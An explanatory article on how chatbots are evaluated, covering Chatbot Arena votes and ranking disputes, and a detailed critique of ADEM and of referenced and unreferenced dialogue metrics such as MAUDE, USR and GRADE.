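Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, collects human judgments of live conversations on a far larger scale and doesn't need anyone to write references. A visitor writes a message and two anonymous language models answer it. The visitor can continue the conversation for as long as they like before voting for one model, a tie, or "both are bad". They see the models' names only after voting.

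By mid-2026 the site had more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, according to *$100M in eight months*, a post by the company's chief executive, Angelopoulos. That is about 20,000 times as many votes as ADEM had ratings, but only about 12 votes per 100 conversations. Voting may not have been available in some conversations, but many visitors probably left without voting, and those who vote may judge differently from those who don't.

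Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the gap between their scores. On the usual scale, with a gap of d points, the chance is:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A gap of 400 points means the stronger model wins ten times out of eleven. The gaps at the top are much smaller. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) lists the first model at 1,527 points and the tenth at 1,501 in the ranking for the third week of November 2026. By the formula, the first would beat the tenth only 54% of the time.

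Measuring such small differences takes a very large number of votes. In early September, the top two models were two points apart, with margins of error of 5 and 4 points, even though they had 27,189 and 72,099 votes, according to that month's edition of *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Margins shrink with the square root of the number of votes, so it would take about ten times as many to tell the two apart. A developer comparing two versions of one chatbot needs about 2,400 votes to show that a 52% preference isn't due to chance, and few developers can wait for that many after every change.

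### The dispute over private testing

Companies benefit greatly from a high rank on Arena, so they have a reason to influence the result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on 2 million contests and 243 models, and found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the month before it released Llama 4.

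The highest of several scores is too high on average, even when the versions are identical, because choosing it favours whichever version was lucky. If each score has standard error s, the average excess is about 0.56s for two versions, 1.54s for ten and 2.25s for fifty.

Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models scored between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can hide the lower score benefits from this noise.

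The two sides also disagree about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions, although elsewhere in the paper they give about 50 points from twenty. LMArena replies that these figures depend on how much they let the simulated versions differ. Its own estimate is 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. This is plausible for identical versions. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, the standard error is about 6 points, and the highest of 50 scores would be expected to be about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, too high.

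Real versions of a model differ, however, and when a developer picks one that voters really prefer, the gain remains as new votes come in. LMArena considers this good because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. But a company with 27 attempts can fit its model to Arena's voters better than a company with one, and what those voters like may not be what other users need.

Singh and colleagues also found that the site showed some companies' models far more often than others'. On their busiest days, models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of contests, compared with 3.3% for the small company Reka. LMArena says that it shows the best models more often to make the site more enjoyable, and that any developer may test as many versions as its capacity allows. It promised to mark retired models clearly and, if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once,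 to label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the critics work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and Arena earns $100 million a year at its current rate by selling evaluation services. Arena's chief executive told the podcast Latent Space that companies can't pay to be added to the public leaderboard or removed from it.

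### A few votes at the top

The ranking can be fragile even when nobody manipulates it. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that removing as few as two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes would change the leading model. In those two votes, a version of GPT-4 had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without these losses, it moved from second place to first.

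This is a worst case, since removing two random votes would almost never matter. Still, the top two models were practically tied, so a company shouldn't make much of being first, and a few careless or dishonest votes could easily decide a close contest. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) describes several ways to manipulate such rankings, including voting on matchups between a model's competitors, and proposes defences.

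Rankings based on expert ratings were much more stable. On MT-bench, where experts compared answers to 80 prepared questions, Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes to change the leader. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) attributes this to the experts and to the dataset's smaller size. Size is an odd explanation, because each vote counts for more in a small dataset. The prepared questions may have helped, and the gaps between models may be larger because MT-bench compares only six.

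Using language models as voters didn't solve the problem. When they judged contests from Chatbot Arena, removing 9 of 49,938 votes changed the leader. On MT-bench, removing 40 of 2,400 votes was enough, a smaller share than was needed when experts voted.

### Standards that rise over time

Ratings also go out of date. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 Arena votes on pairs of models that stayed the same from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the fourteen pairs that people judged often in both years, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

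In 2024, the stronger model in a pair kept winning nearly the same share of the votes that named a winner. Chen and colleagues explain this by suggesting that voters accept an answer only if its quality reaches their threshold. If two answers have qualities of 3.0 and 3.4, a voter with a threshold of 3.2 picks the second and a voter with a threshold of 3.5 rejects both, but both would agree that the second is better.

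Chen and colleagues also found the rise among returning visitors, whom they identified by network address, so new visitors with higher standards are unlikely to be the only cause. The rise persisted when they accounted for the language, subject and difficulty of the messages. They had no access to the text itself, so people may have subtly changed what they asked.

Votes on other unchanged models allow a fairly simple correction. If "both are bad" votes on those models rise from 15% to 20%, five points of any increase for the model in question probably come from the voters. When Chen and colleagues applied a correction of this kind, the average monthly rise fell from 1.40 points to 0.19. The correction works only if someone keeps old models running and pays people to judge them.

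A metric trained on scores from 1 to 5, as ADEM was, learns the standards of the people who rated its training data and still applies them after people have become more demanding. Calibrating for generous and harsh raters won't fix this if the calibration treats each person's generosity as constant.

### How many ratings a metric needs

Farea and colleagues' claim about live conversations therefore holds for reference replies but not for ratings. Nobody can prepare reference replies in advance, and writing them afterwards costs more than judging the system's reply directly. Arena, however, has collected tens of millions of votes on live conversations, although these votes are slow to separate closely matched systems and are biased in several ways.

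Developers still need ratings to check unreferenced metrics, but far fewer than it took to train ADEM. If a metric's true correlation with human ratings is 0.4, about 270 rated replies are enough to estimate it to within 0.1. They need a new set of ratings for each new kind of conversation, and probably after large changes to the chatbot.

Developers can also collect ratings selectively. Mehri and colleagues describe an evaluator from 2016 that requests a human rating only when its own is uncertain, and also estimates how reliable the human rating is. On a site like Arena, a developer could test a metric on the conversations that end in a vote and then use it to score the much larger number that don't. Those scores would be reliable only if the people who leave without voting want roughly the same things as those who vote.

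## Why a metric trained on human ratings failed on new data

Farea and colleagues also claim that referenced metrics like ADEM do badly on out-of-distribution data. Much of the evidence concerns ADEM itself. Their survey repeats an argument by Sinha and colleagues, who wrote that ADEM does not transfer easily to new datasets and cited a retrospective by Ryan Lowe, who worked on both ADEM and MAUDE. ADEM did fail on new data in several ways, but this is evidence against using reference answers only if the reference caused the failures, rather than the training on human ratings.

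### Replies from an unseen source

A developer will usually want to score a new chatbot, whose replies were not in ADEM's training data. Lowe and colleagues simulated this with their dataset, which has replies from four sources: people, two models that pick existing messages (TF-IDF and the Dual Encoder), and one that composes its own (HRED). They trained ADEM without one source, tested it, and repeated this for each source. The table gives Spearman correlations between ADEM's scores and human ratings.

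| Source left out of training | Replies from that source | Whole test set |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Dual Encoder | 0.026 | 0.364 |
| HRED | 0.151 | 0.393 |
| People | 0.216 | 0.292 |
| Average | 0.145 | 0.364 |

Lowe and colleagues conclude that ADEM generalises to every source except the Dual Encoder. They find this particularly surprising for HRED, because when its responses are left out, the training data contain only text that people wrote. But HRED's correlation has a p-value of 0.060, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. With Pearson's correlation, only TF-IDF has a p-value below that threshold.

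They also point out that the correlations on the whole test set are close to the 0.378 that ADEM reached after training on a random three quarters of the data. That comparison is weak evidence about unseen chatbots, since most of the replies in that test set come from sources ADEM saw in training.

Each source supplied about 150 test replies, so each figure in the middle column has a standard error of about 0.08. The Dual Encoder's poor result may be due to chance. The average of 0.145 is more reliable. It is clearly above zero, but so low that ADEM's scores account for only about 2% of the variation in human ratings.

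The drop in ADEM's correlation from its usual 0.428 to 0.145 exaggerates the effect of an unseen source. The 0.428 covers all four sources together, and part of it probably came from ADEM scoring human replies above the chatbots' worse ones. That difference disappears when all the replies come from one source, so the correlation would fall even if ADEM had been trained on that source. A fairer comparison would use ADEM's correlation within each source after training on all four, which Lowe and colleagues don't report.

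### Other raters on the same website

In his post on ML Retrospectives, Lowe writes that he now considers ADEM's generalisation quite poor and that, to his knowledge, nobody has used it to evaluate a chatbot. He also discloses that the paper left out the team's test of ADEM on the Twitter and Ubuntu ratings from *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, in which its scores didn't correlate with the human ratings at all.

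The team had expected ADEM to fail on Ubuntu, where people discuss technical problems. Its failure on the new Twitter data surprised them, because the conversations came from the same website as before and most of the replies came from the same programs. They blamed differences in how they had collected the data, including the choice of raters, who were computer science students in the earlier study and paid crowd workers in the later one. Lowe now thinks they should have published the Twitter result and examined ADEM more closely because of it.

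He gives no figures, and the earlier study had only 100 Twitter replies, so a weak correlation could have gone unnoticed. But a true correlation of 0.43 would almost never come out near zero on 100 replies, so ADEM must have lost most of its accuracy. The change of raters seems unlikely to explain all of this, because the students agreed closely with each other and it would be strange if crowd workers had completely different ideas of a good reply. ADEM may instead have learned something peculiar to its own dataset.

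A student later sent Lowe the results of a check on 84 handmade replies in seven groups. The table gives ADEM's average scores for the four groups that differ in length and relevance.

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Irrelevant | 3.5 | 2.7 |

Short length raised ADEM's score by 0.6 points on average, and relevance raised it by only 0.2. Among short replies, relevance made no difference. The true replies averaged 3.1, while general replies and those the student called trash each averaged 2.9. Lowe cautions that the sample is small and doesn't represent ordinary Twitter data. He suspects the trash replies scored so high because ADEM has a limited vocabulary and replaces words outside it with a placeholder symbol.

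### Reversed, shortened and irrelevant replies

Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Re-evaluating ADEM*, tested ADEM more systematically, using short Twitter conversations whose final replies had averaged at least 4 out of 5 from three human raters. They altered these replies in various ways and replaced them with unsuitable ones. The last column shows how often ADEM scored the new reply higher than the original.

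| Reply | ADEM's average score | Beat the true reply |
|---|---|---|
| True reply | 2.75 | – |
| Words in reverse order | 2.75 | 49% |
| Words shuffled | 2.73 | 47% |
| Nouns only | 2.73 | 51% |
| Nouns, pronouns and verbs only | 2.80 | 57% |
| Punctuation removed | 2.85 | 64% |
| The context repeated | 3.03 | not given |
| "fantastic! how are you?" | 3.18 | 87% |

The true replies should have scored at least 4, and most of the others much less. Sai and colleagues asked people to rate 150 replies that had been reduced to their nouns, pronouns and verbs. The average rating was 2.78, so people noticed the damage, but ADEM's average score rose slightly when the other words were removed.

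ADEM reacts to word order, even though its average score is the same for true and reversed replies. The scores of individual replies before and after reversal had a Pearson correlation of only 0.52, so many of them changed, but about half rose and half fell. Removing the punctuation changed the scores almost as much (a correlation of 0.55), although people rated those replies 4.83 on average. Repeating half of the words at random, which makes a reply plainly unnatural, hardly affected the scores (0.91).

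Sai and colleagues also searched for replies that ADEM would overrate. They collected 470,000 replies from customer service conversations on Twitter and, for each context, picked the one with the highest ADEM score. These scores averaged 3.93, compared with 2.75 for the true replies. A faster method worked backwards from a high score to the vector that would produce it, then tried the 400 real replies with the nearest vectors. The highest-scoring of these averaged 3.62.

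People rated 250 of ADEM's top choices at 1.9 on average. In one conversation, where someone said they were getting over a cold, ADEM gave 2.9 to a reply that hoped the cold would clear up soon and 3.9 to a reply that offered an autographed item.

Taking the highest of 470,000 scores favours replies that the metric overrates, so any imperfect metric would look bad in this test. The result shows that developers shouldn't use ADEM to choose replies or to train a chatbot, since the chatbot could learn to produce the replies that ADEM overrates. It doesn't show how ADEM scores an ordinary chatbot.

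### Too few ratings

When Lowe and colleagues varied the amount of training data, using all the ratings instead of half raised ADEM's correlation by only 0.014. More ratings of the same kind would probably have changed little, which counts against Lowe's first explanation, that the dataset was too small. Ratings of other kinds of reply might have helped more, but this experiment can't show that.

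A shortage of training data can't fully explain ADEM's failure. For their 2020 paper on DailyDialog++, Sai and colleagues retrained ADEM with a target score of 5 for relevant replies and 1 for random ones. Judging by the size of the dataset, they used about 150,000 examples, or 50 times as many as ADEM originally had. ADEM's scores still clustered around the middle of the scale, and it told relevant replies from random ones only 65% of the time.

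A metric does not always need thousands of human ratings. In *Designing Precise and Robust Dialogue Response Evaluators*, Zhao, Lala and Kawahara (2020) built an unreferenced metric on RoBERTa. They first trained it to tell real replies from false ones, then fitted it to 720 human ratings of replies to DailyDialog contexts. Its Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.66 on other DailyDialog replies and 0.69 on PersonaChat, a dataset not used in its training.

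The metric did worse in the opposite direction. When trained on PersonaChat, it reached 0.76 there but only 0.47 on DailyDialog. The choice of training data therefore mattered, even though Zhao and colleagues collected both sets of ratings in the same way. Still, 0.47 on a new dataset is slightly better than ADEM's score on conversations like those it was trained on. ADEM's older encoder may have limited its performance more than the number of ratings did.

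### A preference for short replies

Lowe also attributes the failure to reply length. The crowd workers who wrote replies for the dataset kept them short, and people rated human replies higher than the programs' replies. ADEM could therefore do well by rating shorter replies higher, which Lowe says early versions did.

Lowe and colleagues knew about the problem. In their test set, the correlation between reply length and human rating was 0.27 in magnitude. (They print it as positive, but their text says shorter replies got higher ratings, so it should be negative.) To weaken the link, they grouped the training replies by length and score and used the rarer combinations more often. Lowe doubts this fully worked.

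Higher scores for short replies would explain why ADEM failed on the older Twitter ratings, if short replies weren't better than long ones there, but nobody has checked. The student's 84 replies support this explanation, but the tests in *Re-evaluating ADEM* do not. Cutting replies down to their nouns made them much shorter but barely changed the average score. "I will do" averaged 2.69, well below the 3.18 for the longer "fantastic! how are you?" ADEM seems to give high scores to some short replies, but not simply because they are short.

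### Squared error and cautious scores

ADEM's scores fall in a narrow band. In the tests by Sai and colleagues, the scores had an average of 2.75 and a standard deviation of 0.34, and Lowe recalls that scores between 2 and 3 were the most common. Lowe and colleagues had already noticed that ADEM was too conservative, which they blamed on the squared error used to train it.

Suppose that ADEM can't distinguish replies that deserve a 1 from replies that deserve a 5, and both are equally common. If it predicts 5, its squared error is 0 half the time and 16 the other half, for an average of 8. If it predicts 3, its squared error is always 4. Training therefore pushes its predictions toward 3, although no rater would give these replies that score.

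More generally, when a metric minimises squared error as well as its information allows, the spread of its scores depends on how well it can predict the ratings:

SD of scores = r × SD of human ratings

Here SD is the standard deviation and r is the Pearson correlation between the scores and the ratings. Zhao and colleagues tested ADEM on 90 DailyDialog replies. The correlation was 0.34 and the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.42, so the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.34 × 1.42 = 0.48 for ADEM's scores. The actual figure was 0.51. ADEM's scores therefore vary about as little as one would expect from a metric that predicts quality poorly and has learned to avoid large errors.

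The explanation fits the results on the original test set less well. ADEM's scores there averaged about 2.04, while the human ratings averaged 2.68, and squared error alone would not pull scores that far below the human average.

Squared error also can't explain why ADEM ranks replies badly. Doubling every score's distance from the average would widen ADEM's range without changing its correlations with human ratings. A metric that scored every reply between 2.7 and 2.8 could still rank them perfectly. The narrow range makes ADEM's scores hard to interpret, but something else must cause the high scores for irrelevant replies.

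### A score that is linear in the reply

Sai and colleagues looked for that cause in ADEM's formula, which multiplies the reply's vector by the context's and the reference's and adds the results. For a given context and reference, everything except the reply's vector **r̂** stays fixed, so the formula simplifies to:

score = **a**ᵀ**r̂** − b, where **a** = (Mᵀ**c** + Nᵀ**r**) / β and b = α / β

This is linear in **r̂**. Now take two replies with vectors **r̂**₁ and **r̂**₂ and scores s₁ and s₂, and a third whose vector lies on the straight line between them:

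**r̂**₃ = (1 − t)**r̂**₁ + t**r̂**₂, with t between 0 and 1

Putting this into the formula gives the third reply's score:

s₃ = (1 − t)(**a**ᵀ**r̂**₁ − b) + t(**a**ᵀ**r̂**₂ − b) = (1 − t)s₁ + ts₂

The third score must therefore lie between the other two. For example, let **a** = (1, 0.5) and b = 0. A reply at (1, 2) scores 1 + 1 = 2, and a reply at (3, 4) scores 3 + 2 = 5. The reply halfway between them, at (2, 3), scores 2 + 1.5 = 3.5.

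This can be a problem when a conversation allows very different good replies. One friend might accept the suggestion of a movie and another might propose something active. If both replies score 4.5, any reply whose vector lies between theirs also scores 4.5, even if it is nonsense. No choice of M and N can prevent this. (In the published derivation, the last line subtracts b a second time, which is a slip that doesn't affect the conclusion.)

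Sai and colleagues don't show how often this happens. Each vector has 50 numbers, and real replies rarely lie exactly on a line between two others. A bad reply close to the line would also score too high, but they don't count such cases either.

They also argue that the formula pushes the vectors of different replies together, because ADEM can best separate the scores of two similar replies by moving their vectors closer. But moving the vectors closer shrinks the difference between the scores, which is **a**ᵀ(**r̂**₂ − **r̂**₁). Training ADEM on ratings also couldn't have moved the vectors, since it left the encoder unchanged.

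Sai and colleagues report a conicity of 0.59 for the vectors of 200,000 replies, which they take to mean that the vectors are poorly spread out. Conicity is the average cosine between each vector and the mean of them all, so it is 1 if every vector points the same way. In the DailyDialog++ paper, they report the same value for vectors from their own metric, DEB, but take it to mean that relevant and random replies are well separated. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the second is an average over small groups of replies to the same context. Still, a conicity of 0.59 doesn't prevent a metric from telling good replies from bad ones.

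The argument about lines is sound, but it applies only to scores that are linear in the reply. A metric with a nonlinear final step can avoid the problem, whether or not it uses a reference. For example, if each reply vector is a single number and the metric squares it, replies at −1 and 1 score 1, while a reply at 0 scores 0. Removing the reference from ADEM would leave the context term, which is also linear in the reply. Sai and colleagues suggest only that a nonlinear model might suit the task better.

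### Whether the reference was to blame

Zhao and colleagues blame ADEM's narrow range of scores on comparing replies with a reference. They say *Re-evaluating ADEM* proved this, but it did not. They also scored their 90 replies with each half of ADEM separately. The scores from the reference half had a standard deviation of 0.52, and those from the context half only 0.32, so scores varied less without the reference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that ADEM had come to rely on the reference half and made little use of the context half. If so, the test can't show how well ADEM would have done if it had been trained without a reference.

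Thirteen of the 90 replies were the original human ones, which also served as the references. Without them, the reference half's Pearson correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.21, while the context half's rose from 0.26 to 0.28. This suggests that the reference half did well partly because those replies were exact copies of the references. With so few replies, however, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.1, so the change may be due to chance.

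Exact copies of the reference didn't always score well, either. In an example from Sai and colleagues, the reference was "will it rain tonight?" and ADEM scored an identical reply 2.22, the lowest of six scores. The highest, 2.7, went to the same words in a scrambled order. ADEM made too little use of the reference here, whereas BLEU would have given the copy full marks.

Machine translation allows a clearer comparison because only some of its many reference-based metrics were trained on human ratings. In *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024) collected about 25,000 expert judgments of biomedical translations in 11 language pairs. They measured each metric's lead over simple overlap metrics such as BLEU, both on familiar kinds of text such as news and on the biomedical texts. For metrics trained on ratings, the lead was smaller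 on the biomedical texts and sometimes disappeared. It did not shrink in the same way for BERTScore, which also uses a reference but was not trained on ratings.

COMET, one of the metrics that lost ground, uses the same underlying language model as BERTScore. When Zouhar and colleagues trained that model further on biomedical text, BERTScore improved and COMET didn't, so the weakness came from COMET's training on ratings. Adding 1,000 biomedical ratings raised COMET's correlation from 0.287 to 0.313, and 6,000 raised it to 0.328. (These are Kendall correlations, which compare the order of every pair of translations and are usually lower than Spearman's.) COMET was still the best metric on the biomedical texts. Training on ratings reduced its advantage over BLEU on new material, but it remained useful, whereas ADEM was useless on the older Twitter data.

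Training on human ratings can make a metric more accurate even on unfamiliar text. *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References* (2023) reports that after such training, a metric called Prism became more accurate on an unseen test set, across several kinds of text.

References also cause some failures. *ACES* (2022), a set of deliberately difficult translations, includes wrong translations that share many words with the reference. On these, referenced metrics averaged a correlation of 0.05, compared with 0.23 for unreferenced ones. In dialogue, a reply that repeats most of the reference but changes a crucial word could cause the same failure.

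A reference may make a metric more robust to other kinds of difficult replies. When Sai and colleagues replaced random replies with misleading ones that reuse words from the context, the unreferenced metrics lost between 13 and 22 percentage points of accuracy. A BERT-based metric that compares the reply with a reference lost only 6, falling from 73% to 68%. This metric doesn't use the context, so words taken from the context can't easily distort its score. It started with lower accuracy than the unreferenced metrics but ended about level with the best of them.

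Lowe, Sai and their colleagues attribute ADEM's failure to causes such as too few ratings, a preference for short replies, a squared-error loss and a linear formula, all of which can also affect a metric that uses no reference. Lowe and colleagues trained a version of ADEM that uses the context without a reference, but they report its results only on replies from their own dataset. Testing it on the older Twitter ratings, where the full ADEM failed, could have shown whether removing the reference would have helped.

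## Whether unreferenced metrics hold up on new data

Lowe and colleagues never ran that test on ADEM, but other researchers have tried many unreferenced metrics on data unlike their training data. For example, Sinha and colleagues trained MAUDE on PersonaChat, then had it score replies from DailyDialog, Frames and MultiWOZ without further training. DailyDialog is small talk, like PersonaChat, but in Frames and MultiWOZ one speaker wants to get something done, such as booking a trip.

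The table gives the gap between the average score for suitable replies and the average for replies that don't belong, both for MAUDE and for the three networks trained for comparison. The number in brackets is that gap divided by the typical spread (the standard deviation) of the scores within each group.

| Network | DailyDialog | Frames | MultiWOZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAUDE | 0.351 (1.28) | 0.207 (0.63) | 0.275 (0.89) |
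| DistilBERT-NLI | 0.310 (1.23) | 0.206 (0.75) | 0.274 (1.01) |
| RUBER (unreferenced) | 0.110 (0.81) | 0.109 (0.75) | 0.132 (0.87) |
| InferSent | 0.113 (0.79) | 0.106 (0.66) | 0.150 (0.88) |

The figures in brackets are a fairer comparison than the plain gaps, because a network that uses only a narrow part of the scale has a small gap even when it separates the two groups well. Sinha and colleagues use the plain gaps to conclude that the two BERT-based networks generalise much better than the older ones. By the bracketed figures, the BERT-based networks are clearly ahead on DailyDialog, but on Frames, MAUDE separates suitable replies from unsuitable ones less well than any of the others. If the scores roughly follow normal distributions, MAUDE would score a suitable Frames reply above an unsuitable one about two times in three, compared with one in two by guessing.

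The test also doesn't measure how well MAUDE's scores agree with human ratings. It measures only how well MAUDE distinguishes true replies from false ones, which is the task it was trained for. Sinha and colleagues compared its scores with human ratings only on PersonaChat conversations.

### Six datasets with references

A year later, Yeh and colleagues made the missing comparison by running 23 metrics on 10 datasets with human ratings. They used the developers' released versions where they could. Six of the datasets have a reference reply for each context, so both referenced and unreferenced metrics can score them.

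The table gives turn-level Pearson correlations on those six. ConvAI2 extends PersonaChat, EmpatheticDialogues contains conversations about emotional experiences, and DSTC6 comes from Twitter. GRADE, trained on DailyDialog, represents the topics of a conversation as a graph and scores how naturally the reply continues them. An asterisk marks a correlation that isn't statistically significant, and the last column is a simple average.

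| Metric | Reference | Topical-Chat | PersonaChat | ConvAI2 | DailyDialog | Empathetic | DSTC6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADEM | Yes | −0.060* | −0.141 | −0.060* | 0.064* | −0.036* | 0.151 | −0.01 |
| METEOR | Yes | 0.336 | 0.253 | 0.145 | 0.096* | 0.118 | 0.307 | 0.21 |
| BERTScore | Yes | 0.298 | 0.152 | 0.225 | 0.129 | 0.046* | 0.369 | 0.20 |
| MAUDE | No | 0.044* | 0.345 | 0.351 | −0.036* | 0.007* | 0.195 | 0.15 |
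| USR | No | 0.412 | 0.440 | 0.501 | 0.057* | 0.264 | 0.184 | 0.31 |
| GRADE | No | 0.200 | 0.358 | 0.566 | 0.278 | 0.330 | 0.119 | 0.31 |

MAUDE averages 0.35 on PersonaChat and ConvAI2, the two datasets that resemble its training data, and 0.05 on the other four. ADEM's only significant positive result comes from Twitter, the source of its training data.

Failure on new data seems more closely linked to narrow training than to use of a reference. MAUDE needs no reference but still fails there. METEOR and BERTScore both need one, yet they do no worse than MAUDE on the four datasets unfamiliar to it, averaging 0.21 each. METEOR, which has no training data, also beats MAUDE overall.

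The best unreferenced metrics, including USR, GRADE, DEB and USL-H, beat METEOR by about 0.10. DEB averages 0.30, and USL-H, which combines a check for well-formed replies with measures of relevance and of how likely the wording is, averages 0.31. At the low end, FED averages −0.05. Yeh and colleagues warn against dismissing FED because of this result, since they had to average its scores for many qualities to get an overall one. Still, a developer who picked an unreferenced metric at random could easily end up with one worse than METEOR.

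### Other explanations for the pattern

PersonaChat and ConvAI2, the two datasets that suit MAUDE, may be easier than the others. GRADE never trained on PersonaChat, yet its correlation averages 0.46 on these two datasets and 0.23 on the other four. It also does worse on DailyDialog, the source of its training data, than on ConvAI2. GRADE's drop of 0.23 is not much smaller than MAUDE's drop of 0.30, so a good part of MAUDE's drop is probably unrelated to its training. The main difference is that MAUDE has almost no correlation left after the drop.

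A metric's performance also depends on which chatbots wrote the replies. METEOR averages 0.30 on Topical-Chat, PersonaChat and DSTC6, where the replies come from fairly simple chatbots, and 0.12 on the other three, where they come from better ones. Yeh and colleagues suggest that word overlap can catch a bad reply full of irrelevant words but can't rank replies that are all sensible. A metric without training data can therefore still get worse as chatbots improve. This doesn't explain MAUDE's results, though, because MAUDE does well on ConvAI2, which has stronger chatbots, and badly on Topical-Chat.

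Three of the ten datasets use contexts from DailyDialog, but a metric could look excellent or useless depending on which of them it was tested on. USR's correlation is 0.06 on the one in the table and 0.58 and 0.59 on the other two. GRADE's correlations are 0.28, 0.60 and 0.68. The replies in the other two datasets come from an older type of neural network, and one of the two also includes replies by people, so good and bad replies are easier to tell apart. Raters for one of these two also judged only whether the reply was coherent.

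Context length is a weaker explanation. Contexts average 236 words in Topical-Chat, 98 in PersonaChat and about 25 in ConvAI2 and DailyDialog. MAUDE fails on Topical-Chat and DailyDialog but succeeds on PersonaChat and ConvAI2, even though ConvAI2's contexts are as short as DailyDialog's. Length does matter for other metrics. Most of those built on BERT got worse as contexts grew, while FED and two others built on GPT-2, a language model that writes text from left to right, got better.

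The averages for USR and GRADE are probably too high, because each metric's developers collected some of the test data. Mehri and Eskenazi, who built USR and co-wrote this comparison, made the Topical-Chat and PersonaChat datasets. GRADE's developers made the next three in the table. Developers tend to adjust a metric until it works on the data they have, and Yeh and colleagues found that most metrics do best on the datasets their developers first used.

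On the four datasets that USR's developers did not make, USR averages 0.25, still ahead of METEOR's 0.17. On the three that GRADE's developers did not make, GRADE averages 0.23 and METEOR 0.30, but those three are the datasets with simple chatbots, which suit METEOR. The results of DEB and USL-H are better evidence for unreferenced metrics, because neither metric's developers made any of the six datasets.

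A cleaner test is to change only the metric's training data. In *Parallel Corpora Alignment Framework for Multilingual and Robust Automatic Dialogue Evaluation*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained the same BERT-based network on 3,000 examples from one collection of conversations at a time and tested each version on the same rated datasets. The average Spearman correlation with the ratings was 0.31 after training on DailyDialog and 0.21 after training on one of the least useful collections. The choice of training data therefore affects the results by itself, although DailyDialog had an advantage because several of the test datasets use its conversations.

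### Conversations that only unreferenced metrics can score

Most unreferenced metrics did badly on Yeh and colleagues' two datasets of chatbot conversations without references, although that is where they are supposed to be most useful.

On the dataset that Mehri and Eskenazi collected to test FED, turn-level Pearson correlations were 0.02 for MAUDE, 0.11 for USR and 0.13 for GRADE. DynaEval did best at 0.32, though it averaged only 0.13 on the six datasets with references. It represents the whole conversation as a graph of connected turns, which may help on this dataset because the contexts average almost 12 turns.

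The second dataset has 2,200 conversations from DSTC9, a 2020 competition, averaging 27 turns each. No metric correlated above 0.15 with human ratings of whole conversations. Averaging the scores for each of the 20 chatbots raised some metrics' correlations a lot. FlowScore, which tracks how information develops from turn to turn, ranked the chatbots almost as people did, with a system-level correlation of 0.91. GRADE had a correlation of −0.67, so it tended to give higher scores to the worse chatbots. With 20 chatbots, neither correlation is likely to be due to chance.

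FlowScore's success didn't carry over to the first dataset, where its correlations were close to zero. A developer with a new chatbot could not have known in advance to choose FlowScore over GRADE.

### Training on ratings without a reference

ADEM needed a reference and learned from human ratings. The RoBERTa metric from Zhao and colleagues also learned from ratings but needs no reference, so it helps to separate the two properties. Zhao and colleagues also trained the full RUBER, which uses a reference but no ratings, on DailyDialog and on PersonaChat. The table gives the Pearson correlations of the RoBERTa metric and RUBER with human ratings.

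| Metric and training data | Tested on DailyDialog | Tested on PersonaChat |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa metric, DailyDialog | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| RoBERTa metric, PersonaChat | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| RUBER, DailyDialog | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| RUBER, PersonaChat | 0.06 | 0.58 |

Each column uses the same test replies. On DailyDialog, the RoBERTa metric falls by 0.14 when it is trained on PersonaChat instead. On PersonaChat, it falls by 0.06 when it is trained on DailyDialog. RUBER falls by 0.31 and 0.46 in the same two cases, to near zero.

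Whether a metric was trained on ratings therefore doesn't determine how well it works on new conversations. RoBERTa's pretraining on a huge amount of varied text may be the main reason for the difference. Adding ratings to RUBER's training raised its correlation on DailyDialog from 0.37 to 0.45, but Zhao and colleagues don't report how that version did on PersonaChat. The two metrics also differ in too many ways to tell whether the reference contributed to RUBER's losses.

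This was also a mild test, because the subject changed but the types of chatbot and the rating task did not. The replies ranged from the original human ones to random lines from other conversations, so their quality varied much more than it would when a developer compares two decent chatbots.

Trained on about 100 rated replies, the RoBERTa metric correlated with human ratings almost as well as when it was trained on all 720. If that holds elsewhere, retraining a metric for a new kind of conversation would take far fewer ratings than it did for ADEM.

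### Training on more kinds of conversation

Training a metric on a wider range of conversations does not always improve it. In *MDD-Eval*, Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues (2021) first retrained three existing metrics on conversations pooled from four collections, then tested them on six rated datasets. USL-H's average Spearman correlation rose from 0.347 to 0.369, but GRADE's fell from 0.394 to 0.379 and USR's from 0.358 to 0.317. On PersonaChat, USR's correlation fell from 0.571 to 0.174.

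They blame the random negative samples, some of which fit their new context by chance while many others are too easy to reject. Their own metric, MDD-Eval, uses a method called self-training to get better examples:

1. A "teacher" network learns from DailyDialog++ to sort replies into relevant, random and misleading ones. People wrote the relevant and misleading replies.
2. A program makes many new replies to contexts from all four collections. It damages real replies, paraphrases them, swaps in lines from elsewhere, fills in blanked-out words and has chatbots write new ones.
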